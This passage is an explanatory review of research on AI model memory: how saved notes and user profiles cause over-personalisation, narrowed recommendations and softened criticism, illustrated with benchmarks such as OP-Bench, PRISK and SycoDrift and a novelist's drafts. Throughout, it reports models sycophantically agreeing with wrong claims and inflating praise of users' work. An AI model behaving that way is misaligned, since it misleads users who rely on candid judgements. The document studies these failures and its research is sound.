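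A summary is quicker to read than a long list, but the user can correct only what it shows. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that this makes ChatGPT's newer memory harder to audit. The summary does give users some control over retrieval that a bare list lacks, because OpenAI lets them add instructions there about which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when.

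Temporary chats suit a user who expects to say something misleading. They do not create or update memories, but in ChatGPT they can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. People seldom expect to become irritated, so the complaint about lists would probably have come in an ordinary chat.

A user who switches memory off gives up the useful memories along with the bad ones. Products also differ in how they treat chats held while memory was off. If a user pauses Claude's memory and later turns it back on, the conversations held in between stay out of it. OpenAI warns that turning ChatGPT's memory back on may create new memories from any chats still in the history, so a complaint made while it was off could be saved as a memory months later.

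None of these controls handles an application error well when the note is accurate and relevant. Suppose a user slightly prefers prose to lists, and the assistant follows that note even when it gives steps that must happen in order. She can delete the note, but then the assistant loses accurate information about her. She can add "unless I need instructions", but only if she foresees the exception. Otherwise she has to correct the answer in the chat.

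### Sorting memories without the user

An assistant could also draw boundaries by itself. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to sort memories under headings before a model reads them. They changed only the layout, keeping the same memories and models.

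In the ordinary layout, the model received the memories as one flat list. In another, a language model sorted them into eleven fixed domains, such as health, finance and housing. A more flexible version could add up to two domains when several memories didn't fit any of the eleven. The last layout was a tree, with subheadings such as "medications" under each domain.

The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on a benchmark called PersistBench and had another model judge the answers. In 200 of the benchmark's cases, a memory from one part of life might wrongly affect an answer about another. In another 200, a memory might encourage sycophancy, and in 100 the model should use a memory. For comparison, the researchers also tried two other methods. One kept the flat list but told the model to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary. The other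 supplied only memories close enough in meaning to the request.

| What the model received | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Failed to use a helpful memory properly |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed domains | about 50% | 24.4% |
| Flexible domains | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Flat list with the instruction | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Flexible domains with the instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |
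| Only memories close to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible domains helped all seven models and reduced the errors without making the assistant more forgetful. The tree helped less, with an average improvement of 4.2 percentage points. Sycophancy fell only from 96.5 per cent to about 95. The gain from headings is also small compared with the gain from the instruction, which halved the first kind of error but caused a moderate loss of helpful memories.

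The model still reads the memories under every heading and can ignore the headings, so they don't confine a memory the way a ChatGPT project does. Leaving distant memories out altogether is closer to confinement, but when the system automatically decided which to exclude, based on similarity of meaning, it lost most of the helpful ones. Hannoon and colleagues didn't test boundaries chosen by users, so their results can't show whether people would draw better ones.

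Sorting memories by part of life also works best when each memory clearly belongs to one part. Hannoon and colleagues found that errors remained when a memory was ambiguous, spanned several domains, or was put in the wrong one by the sorting model. A note about lists fits no domain well, and would probably go under "personal", with hobbies and pets, while the boiler belongs under "housing". That might keep the note from affecting the boiler instructions, but it might also lead the model to ignore a user who can't bear lists anywhere. The benchmark also supplies at most about 16 memories per request, far fewer than a long-standing user may have.

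### The work left to the user

Willison noticed the sign because it was large and blue. Most influences are less obvious, and people can't correct ones they don't notice. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives the example of a detail shared while asking for dinner ideas, which can silently resurface when the user asks about work or money.

Checking the list regularly would catch some of these cases. In Dash and colleagues' data, 9 per cent of entries had weak support or none, so a typical user with 32 entries would have about three to find. Reading 32 short notes takes a few minutes, but judging them is harder, because an entry such as "User likes Nirvana" looks harmless until the user imagines which later requests it might affect. Users also have to keep checking. OpenAI says that saved memories tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time, which is one of its reasons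 for having ChatGPT update them in the background. This saves users some upkeep, but a summary they have checked can change afterwards.

When Microsoft launched memory in Bing, it planned to let users see and edit their profiles, according to Mikhail Parakhin, whom Willison quotes. Users objected so strongly to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" that the team "had to hide it". Hiding the profiles spared users' feelings but also kept them from challenging the descriptions. A dated record of what someone said would be less insulting than a judgement of their character, and easier to check.

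Deletion may not be final either. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a memory from ChatGPT completely to delete the saved entry and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to clear it from the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. If the user deletes only the note about lists, the background process could draw the same conclusion again from the job conversation. In May 2025, Willison understood that archiving a chat would keep it from influencing later ones, but OpenAI now includes archived chats among the places to clear. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, found in July 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring back memories that users had deleted.

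### Defaults and visible sources

Supporters of user control can reply that most of this work comes from poor design. If the assistant displayed "Saved: dislikes bulleted lists" when the user complained, she could correct it while the fourteen bullets were still on the screen. Anthropic already does something like this for sensitive topics. Once a user allows Claude to store them, Claude shows a notice each time it saves one. The notices needn't overwhelm users. In the conversations Dash and colleagues studied, about one message in eleven led to an entry, and a user could ignore any notice that looked right.

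Showing sources beneath an answer can help her catch errors she missed earlier. If the boiler instructions came with a link to the old complaint, she could see what had gone wrong without searching the settings. Willison praised an early version of Claude's memory because it displayed each search of past chats as it happened. Sources help less when the list is incomplete, as OpenAI says ChatGPT's may be, and they don't help users who don't check them.

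If users never review their saved notes, the default determines what is kept. An assistant could apply each new note about style only to the project or kind of task that produced it, and extend it only if the user agreed. Someone who disliked all lists would then have to say so again or approve the wider rule, but someone who had only been annoyed by one answer wouldn't need to do anything.

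## Do remembered preferences distort recommendations?

Stored preferences can change what an assistant recommends as well as how it formats an answer. Suppose a user rejects a restaurant suggestion as "too noisy" and, months later, asks where to hold a friend's thirtieth birthday party. If the assistant stored that comment as a general preference for quiet places, it may leave out lively venues that would suit the party.

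A user's old remark that she dislikes noise could distort an assistant's later answers. The assistant might suggest only quiet places for a party, which narrows her choice. It might mention her dislike of noise in an answer about train times, where it is irrelevant. If she asks which restaurants in town are the most popular, it might name only those quiet enough for her, which answers a different question. She may be glad not to hear about noisy places, so narrowing her choice is a distortion only when it removes options she would have found useful.

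Researchers have measured each of these effects, but mostly with full user profiles or with preferences they treated as settled. Their results show how stored preferences affect an answer, but not directly how a single remark does.

### Personal details in unrelated answers

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-personalisation with 1,700 items about 20 users. The users come from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between people, which the researchers recast as conversations between a user and an assistant. Two annotators had to approve each item, and a senior annotator settled disagreements.

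The items test for irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Of the 418 irrelevance items, 318 have nothing to do with the user's interests. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The other 100 are bait questions, which resemble the user's interests but aren't about them. The 882 repetition items are related but distinct questions about something the user likes. The 400 sycophancy items test whether the model will accept a false claim, take the user's side in a dilemma, or confirm a memory that it doesn't have.

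A language model scored the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy. For repetition, the researchers converted each answer into a row of numbers and calculated

repetition score = 1 − average similarity between all pairs of answers

The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their rows, which here runs from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average similarity across all pairs of answers. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. A higher score means more varied answers, but variety isn't always desirable. For example, if a vegetarian asks ten questions about dinner, all ten answers should be meatless.

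Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with four memory methods. The simplest method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up related material from past conversations. Mem0, MemU and MemOS do more to extract or organise information first. The table gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Test | No memory | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
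|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 99.6 | 69.0 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| Bait | 95.2 | 40.2 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 23.2 |
| Repetition | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 40.0 |
| False fact | 88.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| Dilemma | 87.8 | 67.0 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| False memory | 26.4 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 14.0 | 15.9 |

Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent relative to the same models without it. These figures need some caution because they weight the tests differently across memory methods. For the four models in the paper's main results, the published falls range from 26.2 to 53.2 per cent. If every item counts equally, the falls are still large, at about 26 to 48 per cent.

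The researchers also conclude that more sophisticated memory systems over-personalise more. This is clearest for irrelevant references, where RAG did much better than the other three methods. But RAG produced the most repetitive answers with both Qwen models in the main results. The researchers built the questions with language models, and each test covers a single exchange, so the scores don't show how often over-personalisation happens in ordinary use.

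### Why irrelevant memories reach the answer

The memory systems retrieved many entries even for questions unrelated to the user's past conversations. Most of these entries were only slightly similar to the question. The systems seem to return weak matches rather than nothing, perhaps because their developers worried more about missing a useful memory than including a useless one.

A stricter similarity threshold might keep mentions of cooking out of an answer about HTTPS, but it wouldn't solve the problem of bait, where the entries MemU retrieved averaged around 80 per cent similarity to the question. A note about noisy restaurants would likewise be close in meaning to almost any question about where to eat, including one about the most popular places in town.

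Hu and colleagues then examined attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the others in its context. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. They call this "memory hijacking" and suggest that it may lead directly to over-personalised answers.

Attention weights alone don't establish that the memories affected the answers. A word can receive a large weight without changing the output much, and a model might also attend to a memory while rejecting it. The comparison with the memory-free models is better evidence of cause, because adding memories changed the answers, but it doesn't show that the extra attention was the reason. To test that, researchers would have to reduce only the attention to the memories and check whether the answers improved.

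### A favourite book

Remembered preferences can distort answers that still look sensible. TechCrunch's *How memory tools can make AI models worse* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. They recorded that a user's favourite book was *Station Eleven* and then asked models to name a bestselling dystopian book. The models became far more likely to name *Station Eleven*, especially when they used the memory tools Mem0 and Zep. In their paper, the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling relevant context from "irrelevant anchors". TechCrunch gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear from its account.

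The user asked for a bestseller, and *Station Eleven*, a novel about life after a pandemic, is a defensible answer. Someone who saw only that reply would have no reason to suspect that memory had influenced it. The models leaned towards a bestseller that this user liked, but that distortion shows up only when researchers compare how often models give that answer with and without the stored favourite.

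Dan Bikel, Writer's head of AI, told TechCrunch that the risk grows each time a system stores and retrieves another preference. As TechCrunch describes it, the book experiment involves only one preference, so it doesn't test this claim. A favourite book is also a stable preference by definition. A single remark that a novel was good is much weaker evidence of a user's tastes, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model would give it the same weight.

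Condensing a conversation into notes may worsen the distortion because the notes leave out so much. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with users who had voiced doubtful beliefs. On moral questions, models using extracted notes switched from the right answer to the user's view 31.2 per cent of the time. With the same instructions but the original conversation instead of notes, the rate fell to 21.4 per cent. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) explains that extraction keeps the user's claim but discards the assistant's objections. The study tested beliefs rather than preferences, but a preference such as "Too noisy" could lose its context in the same way.

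*MemBubble* (2026) measures the loss of variety more directly, using 1,000 cases built from real conversations with assistants. Each case contains a conversation that includes a preference, placed among unrelated conversations and followed by a question. The researchers measured the entropy of the answers, which is high when a model spreads its answers evenly over many options and low when it keeps choosing the same few. With memory systems, entropy was on average 34.7 per cent lower than when the model received the whole history. For a model that had been choosing evenly among ten options, a fall of that size would be equivalent to choosing evenly among four or five.

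The models in both conditions had access to the preference, so the difference must come from how the memory systems selected and presented the history. The preference also comes from one conversation, which makes *MemBubble* closer to the noisy restaurant case than a test with a full user profile would be. But it compares ways of supplying a history and doesn't test whether a preference mentioned once affects recommendations differently from one mentioned repeatedly.

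### Useful options left out

A narrow answer could still contain everything the user needs. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a method called PRISK to test whether memory removes useful options from the answers of 13 models. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, or with both. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences.

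To test for narrowing, the researchers combined 50 profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the options the models suggested for each request, about 20 on average, and marked the ones that would be useful to each user. A reply's score is the share of these useful options that it includes. If ten would help the user and the reply mentions four, it scores 40 per cent.

The other two tests cover irrelevant references and sycophancy. A language model judged whether each reply included unnecessary personal details. It also judged whether the reply affirmed someone who was clearly at fault, or gave up a neutral position to suit the user's preferences. The table shows the 13 models' average scores as percentages.

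| What the score measures | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The scores fall by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percentage points from the first column to the last. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but in relative terms the models lost about half of the useful options and about 71 per cent of their resistance to sycophancy.

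The profile did more damage than the retrieved conversations on all three measures. This may be partly because the system always supplied the profile but decided from the question whether to retrieve any conversations. The difference matters for products that keep a summary of the user, as ChatGPT does. But PRISK's profiles contain far more than tastes, so remembered preferences can't explain all of the narrowing. The omissions varied with gender, age and physical health, and the researchers found that they reinforced social stereotypes.

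The measure of narrowing also favours long answers. A reply that gives only the four best of ten useful options scores 40 per cent, while one that lists all ten in no particular order scores 100. Someone choosing a restaurant may well prefer the shorter list. Leaving out an option is harder to justify when the assistant does it because of the user's age or sex, since the user never asked it to.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. Almost 95 per cent of the replies switched sides. This is much better evidence of cause than a measure of attention, because the researchers changed the stored preference itself. However, the result comes from the test of neutrality, not the one that counts useful options.

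Checking an answer only for personal details can be misleading, as GPT-5.4-mini's results show. With both kinds of user information, it scored 96.5 per cent for avoiding irrelevant details, the best result of any model. But it included only 39 per cent of the useful options, down from 86.5 per cent when it had no information about the user. An assistant can therefore avoid mentioning that a user dislikes noise and still leave out every lively restaurant.

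Asking the model to consider whether the information is necessary has a similarly uneven effect. This step raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91 per cent, but raised the share of useful options only from 31 to 39 per cent. Users would see fewer irrelevant references, but they still couldn't see most of the omissions, which would remain.

PRISK's automatic judgements are reasonably reliable, since six annotators agreed with them 84 to 90 per cent of the time on a sample of 102 records. But the test conditions are harsher than those of ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately supplied conversations that were close to the question in topic but did not help to answer it.

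### Serving the same preference again

An accurate and relevant preference can also become tiresome if the assistant keeps using it. A user who likes quiet restaurants may welcome the first two suggestions based on that preference, then tire of them. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this "fatigue" in *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark from Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, and count it as a form of over-personalisation, along with irrelevance, sycophancy and inappropriate references.

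The benchmark places each request within a continuing history of the user's activity instead of testing it in isolation. The same reply can therefore be a reasonable use of a preference the first time and an overuse of it later. OP-Bench's repetition score can show that a set of answers is monotonous, but it doesn't account for what the user has already received.

PersonaMem-v3 covers 200 users and more than a million actions on social media, such as likes, comments and skipped posts. The users are composites. To protect people's privacy, an earlier project pooled the activity of about ten people with overlapping interests and drew new histories from the pool. A language model then added biographies, chatbot conversations and other details.

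In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues suggest that there may be an "over-personalization tax", where models that get better at using what they know about someone also overuse it. But adding a memory module increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others. In OP-Bench's main results, every memory method lowered the overall score. This difference is probably partly due to the baselines, because PersonaMem-v3's agents can search the user's records even without a memory module, whereas OP-Bench's memory-free models know nothing about the user.

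The benchmark also uses a strict rule for what counts as a preference. An explicit reaction, such as a like or a comment, is worth one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, half a point. A long-term preference needs at least 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest, such as a trip or a purchase, needs only three. Jiang and colleagues treat an isolated contradiction as noise and never infer a preference from a single skipped post.

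A single "Too noisy" would therefore never become a preference in PersonaMem-v3. The benchmark in effect assumes that an assistant should wait for repetition, and its thresholds were chosen by trial rather than by testing whether waiting improves recommendations. A model that over-personalises on this benchmark is usually overusing a well-supported preference, so the results provide little evidence about overfitting to one remark.

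### Weighing the losses against the gains

A model that knows nothing about a user can't bring her love of cooking into an answer about HTTPS, so it is almost guaranteed a nearly perfect score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation. Hu and colleagues treat this model's overall score as an upper limit for models with memory. But an assistant could reach that score by forgetting every user, and it would then be unable to follow a preference someone had stated the month before.

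Other tests have the opposite bias. In PrefEval, the stated preference is always relevant, so an assistant always has good reason to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) has a judge compare replies written with and without memory. The reply with memory passes only if it reflects the preference in a way that the other doesn't. If the reply without memory already suits the user, an assistant that sensibly gives the same answer with memory fails. RPEval avoids both biases because it includes relevant and irrelevant preferences.

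Hu and colleagues tried to measure both over-personalisation and recall by pairing OP-Bench with LoCoMo's questions about what users had said. They tested five ways of filtering or condensing retrieved memories across different models and memory systems, for a total of 40 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent but often lowered LoCoMo scores, by as much as 8.5 per cent. The methods that preserved recall raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 per cent. On OP-Bench, every combination still scored well below the model without memory.

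The separate memory systems don't show a neat trade-off between accurate recall and over-personalisation. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS answered 77.9 per cent of the LoCoMo questions correctly, according to a judge model, and was among the systems that over-personalised most. Mem0 also over-personalised heavily but answered only 6.1 per cent correctly. How the researchers set up the software may have greatly affected that score. Bensal and colleagues used the company's hosted version of Mem0 and got 73.6 per cent right on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

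*ZifaMem* (2026), a paper by the developers of a memory system, reports gains in how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed users' preferences. With Mem0, another memory system, the model scored about 0.64 for content and 0.66 for style, both 0.146 higher than with the raw history. The developers have an interest in showing that memory helps, but their own system did no better than Mem0. *MemBubble* also compares memory systems with the full history and finds less variety with the memory systems. Condensing a history may make a preference easier to follow and, for the same reason, harder to set aside.

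Usefulness ratings for PRISK's replies didn't fall in proportion to the changes that the researchers measured. Some users may like personal touches that a benchmark counts as errors. But ratings can't settle the question, because a person judging a list of quiet restaurants may not think of the lively ones left out.

Whether memory improves recommendations overall also depends on how often users make requests that need it. As an invented example, suppose memory improves 60 per cent of answers to requests that need it and spoils 20 per cent of answers to other requests, and that a spoiled answer does as much harm as an improved one does good. Memory then helps overall only if more than 25 per cent of requests need it. An assistant that mainly plans meals for someone with firm tastes could easily exceed that share, but one that mainly answers questions about web protocols probably wouldn't.

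## Do remembered preferences distort criticism of the user's work?

A novelist shows an assistant the first draft of her novel and asks what is wrong with it. The assistant replies that the middle third is dull and that the heroine has no reason to leave home. When the novelist types "That's a bit harsh", the assistant softens its reply and stores a note, "User prefers gentle feedback". Over the next year she submits four more drafts, and the assistant calls each one promising and suggests a few small changes.

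A user who suspects that an assistant is leaving out lively restaurants can look at a map. The novelist can't check for missing criticism in the same way, because she asked for help with a draft she couldn't judge herself. She may well take the lack of criticism to mean that her writing has improved.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what she loses. Suppose that 30 per cent of her drafts are ready to send to an agent. A candid critic approves 90 per cent of the ready drafts and 10 per cent of the others. When this critic approves a draft, the probability that it is ready is

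(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

Now suppose that the assistant approves 95 per cent of the ready drafts and 60 per cent of the others. The probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40

She learns little from this approval, because 30 per cent of her drafts were ready anyway. She could allow for the change if she knew about it, but she cannot detect it from the replies.

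### Tone and judgement

She may have said "harsh" because she found the wording rude, thought the verdict too severe, or had had a bad evening. The note about gentle feedback fits all three explanations, but only the first is purely about tone, meaning how the assistant words its criticism. The assistant's judgement covers which faults it reports, how serious it thinks they are and whether it thinks the draft is ready.

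The user may choose the tone of criticism. "The middle third is dead weight" and "The middle third slows the story, and I'd cut most of it before an agent sees this" differ in tone but express the same judgement. "The middle third could be a touch tighter" is gentler still, but it weakens the judgement so much that a writer who read it wouldn't know to cut a hundred pages.

A novelist might ask an assistant for only the three biggest problems in her draft because a list of thirty would stop her writing. The assistant can do this without changing its judgement, as long as it doesn't imply that there are no other problems. Her aims can properly affect the judgement, since a slow middle third does more damage to a thriller than to a family saga. The assistant should therefore use a note that she is writing a thriller when it assesses the draft, and a note about how she takes criticism only when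 it words the reply.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its grading instructions. A polite opening doesn't count as sycophancy if the model goes on to correct the user. However, a reply that begins "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong often does count, because the agreement is misleading. *PersistBench* (2026), the benchmark that Hannoon and colleagues used to test memories sorted under headings, doesn't penalise politeness either.

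Models may struggle to separate supporting users from agreeing with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and the rule for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

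The researchers then trained a small Llama model with the rules for 20 such values and, separately, with rules that favoured the opposite of each value. The models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for their opposites. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points. The team had picked values likely to produce this effect, and with 20 values picked at random the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a request for a kinder manner can weaken a model's corrections, but not how often this happens. A model could likewise misread the remembered preference "User prefers gentle feedback" as a request for weaker criticism, but would be much less likely to misread "Word criticism gently, but report every serious fault" that way.

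### Flattery before memory

Assistants flattered writers before gaining lasting memories. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. In some requests the user said they really liked or really disliked the text, and in others that they had or hadn't written it. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user liked it and more negative when the user disliked it.

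This is still one of the closest tests of the novelist's problem, because it concerns criticism of a piece of writing and changes only one remark. But that remark was part of the request and was about the text being criticised. The experiment didn't test whether a remark about one poem would affect comments on the next, and it used assistants that are now several generations old.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed that this change and others had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

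This failure came from pooled feedback and affected even people who had never rated a reply. If the novelist had used ChatGPT that week, deleting the note about gentle feedback wouldn't have restored candid criticism. OpenAI did say that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this was widespread.

Both cases suggest that people reward flattery and that training passes it on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the first half of that explanation in three collections of human judgements, in which people had chosen between replies. A language model scored each reply from 0, for a strong challenge to the user's claim, to 6, for explicit agreement. The researchers then calculated

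agreeability gap = P(preferred reply is more agreeable) − P(preferred reply is less agreeable)

The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection of ratings by paid workers, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

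People also tended to prefer agreement when it was appropriate. For valid claims about the user's own actions or work, the gaps were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points in the same order. For unverifiable claims of this kind, they were 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5. On the whole, these people didn't simply want models to tell them they were right, though there were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

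A weak preference could still do harm, because training can strengthen it. In the experiment with grading rules, the gap between each value and its opposite grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers didn't train a model on the human judgements, so they can't show how much flattery those judgements would produce.

### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested whether a model becomes more agreeable when it knows the user. They asked 38 American students to use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to other models and checked whether the models' answers changed.

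They first looked at agreement sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only stories whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and had ChatGPT rewrite them so that any of the students might have sent them. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and they counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

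Each model answered with no information about the user, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. The table shows the share of replies that were sycophantic when the model had no information, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had the conversations and when it had the profile.

| Model | No information | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
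|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With an increase of 45 points, Gemini would tell about three quarters of these users that they had done nothing wrong, up from fewer than a third. GPT 5.1's results show that such an increase isn't inevitable, at least with this kind of profile.

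The content of the profiles may not have been the main cause. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to its agreeableness. Some models also became more agreeable, Llama by 15 points and Gemini by 9, after conversations that had nothing to do with the student. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information in the profiles. If so, the assistant might have judged the novelist's drafts more kindly as soon as she switched memory on, even if she had never called any criticism harsh.

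The second part of the study looked at perspective sycophancy, or excessive mirroring of the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each answer matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its answers matched them about a quarter to half a point more closely than when it had inferred nothing.

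A writer's tastes might work in the same way. An assistant has to know that she thinks adverbs are fine before it can mirror that view, but it can tell her that a draft is promising without knowing anything about her.

The study used real conversations, which is rare in this field, but the participants were all students, and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves instead of testing a commercial product. The model that graded the advice agreed with the majority of three people 81.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also had to discard more than a third of the student conversations for Llama because it answered them with nonsense. Like the novelist, a user who asks "Was I wrong?" is requesting a verdict, but on their conduct rather than on something they have made.

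### The user's profile and other people's

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from 953 invented users, to separate the effect of a profile from the effect of extra text. Each message contains a doubtful claim and pressures the model to accept it. The claims concern facts, morals, the user's view of herself, the user's plans and work, or the nature of AI. Unlike earlier tests, SycoDrift labels each claim by how well the evidence supports it, so a model loses marks only when it fails to challenge a claim it should have challenged, which the researchers call inappropriate agreement.

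The 14 models tested agreed inappropriately with about 22 per cent of the messages when they had no other information. The table shows how this rate changed when other text came before the message.

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| Another person's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| The user's past conversations | +1.7 |
| Another person's past conversations | +2.2 |
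| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The user's profile and past conversations | +3.53 |

A one-paragraph profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in every model tested, by between 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had almost no effect, so the increase depends on the profile matching the user.

Showing the models another person's conversations raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than showing them the user's own, so they can't have been responding only to this user's preferences. Personal chat of any kind may make them more agreeable, whereas a conversation about maths doesn't. A novelist who has spent months telling an assistant about her family could therefore get softer criticism of her work, even if the assistant has stored no preference about feedback.

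The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 11.6 points for claims about AI, 5.2 for facts and 6.0 for the user's view of herself. If the study included equal numbers of all five kinds of claim, as planned, the overall increase implies an average of about 6 points across the other two, morals and the user's own plans and work. This is only an inference from the totals, but it gives no reason to think that feedback on the user's work is unaffected.

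The wording of the message may matter more than the profile. When users sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, models without a profile agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.0 per cent when users invited criticism. The researchers wrote different messages for the two groups, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the novelist can do a fair amount to get candid criticism by inviting it, whatever the assistant has stored.

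In a further analysis close to her remark, two language models rated how strongly each profile suggested that the user wanted agreement, for example by describing someone who "finds disagreement uncomfortable". Adding a profile increased agreement slightly more for these users. But without profiles, the tested models had agreed with them slightly less than with others, and adding the profiles only removed that difference. The researchers treat this as a pattern in their data, not as evidence of a cause. On these results, a note that someone dislikes disagreement isn't obviously worse than any other accurate description of her.

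SycoDrift is a stress test, and its invented users express their preferences more clearly than real people do. When three of the researchers checked 299 replies, the automatic grader matched their majority verdict 92 per cent of the time. In every mismatch, the grader had flagged inappropriate agreement where the researchers hadn't, so the absolute rates are probably too high. The scoring also works only for claims that a grader can check, which excludes questions of taste, such as whether the middle third of a novel is dull.

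### When agreement is right

Suppose the novelist had replied, "She leaves because of the letter in chapter two." If the assistant had overlooked the letter, it should have withdrawn its criticism. A test that counted every change of mind as flattery would penalise that correction. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier test, SycEval, in which models changed their answers after users objected about 58 per cent of the time, mostly from a wrong answer to a right one.

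Researchers also use the word sycophancy for different things. Jain and colleagues look for advice that finds no fault with the user, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues look for a failure to challenge a doubtful claim. OP-Bench and PRISK, which found more sycophancy when models had memories or profiles, include cases where the model takes the user's side in a dispute. *PARROT* reports that scores for the several kinds of sycophancy tested by another benchmark, Syco-bench, had correlations below 0.3. A model that does well on one kind may therefore do badly on another, and none of these scores reliably predicts how a model would treat a manuscript.

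The choice of cases also affects the totals. Models failed nearly all of the sycophancy cases in Hannoon and colleagues' experiment, but the stored memories in *PersistBench* contain plainly false or very extreme opinions, whereas feedback such as "That's a bit harsh" is much milder.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of stories, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers, and ask an assistant to review each story with and without one stored remark. They could count the faults it reported, compare its verdicts on whether the story was ready, and have readers rate the tone separately. If the tone softened but the fault counts and verdicts stayed the same, the assistant would have used the remark properly.

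### A profile that contradicts the evidence

The best evidence from professional work comes from finance, where answers are easier to check. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings. They invented beliefs and preferences for each user that favoured a wrong answer. They also told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to try again.

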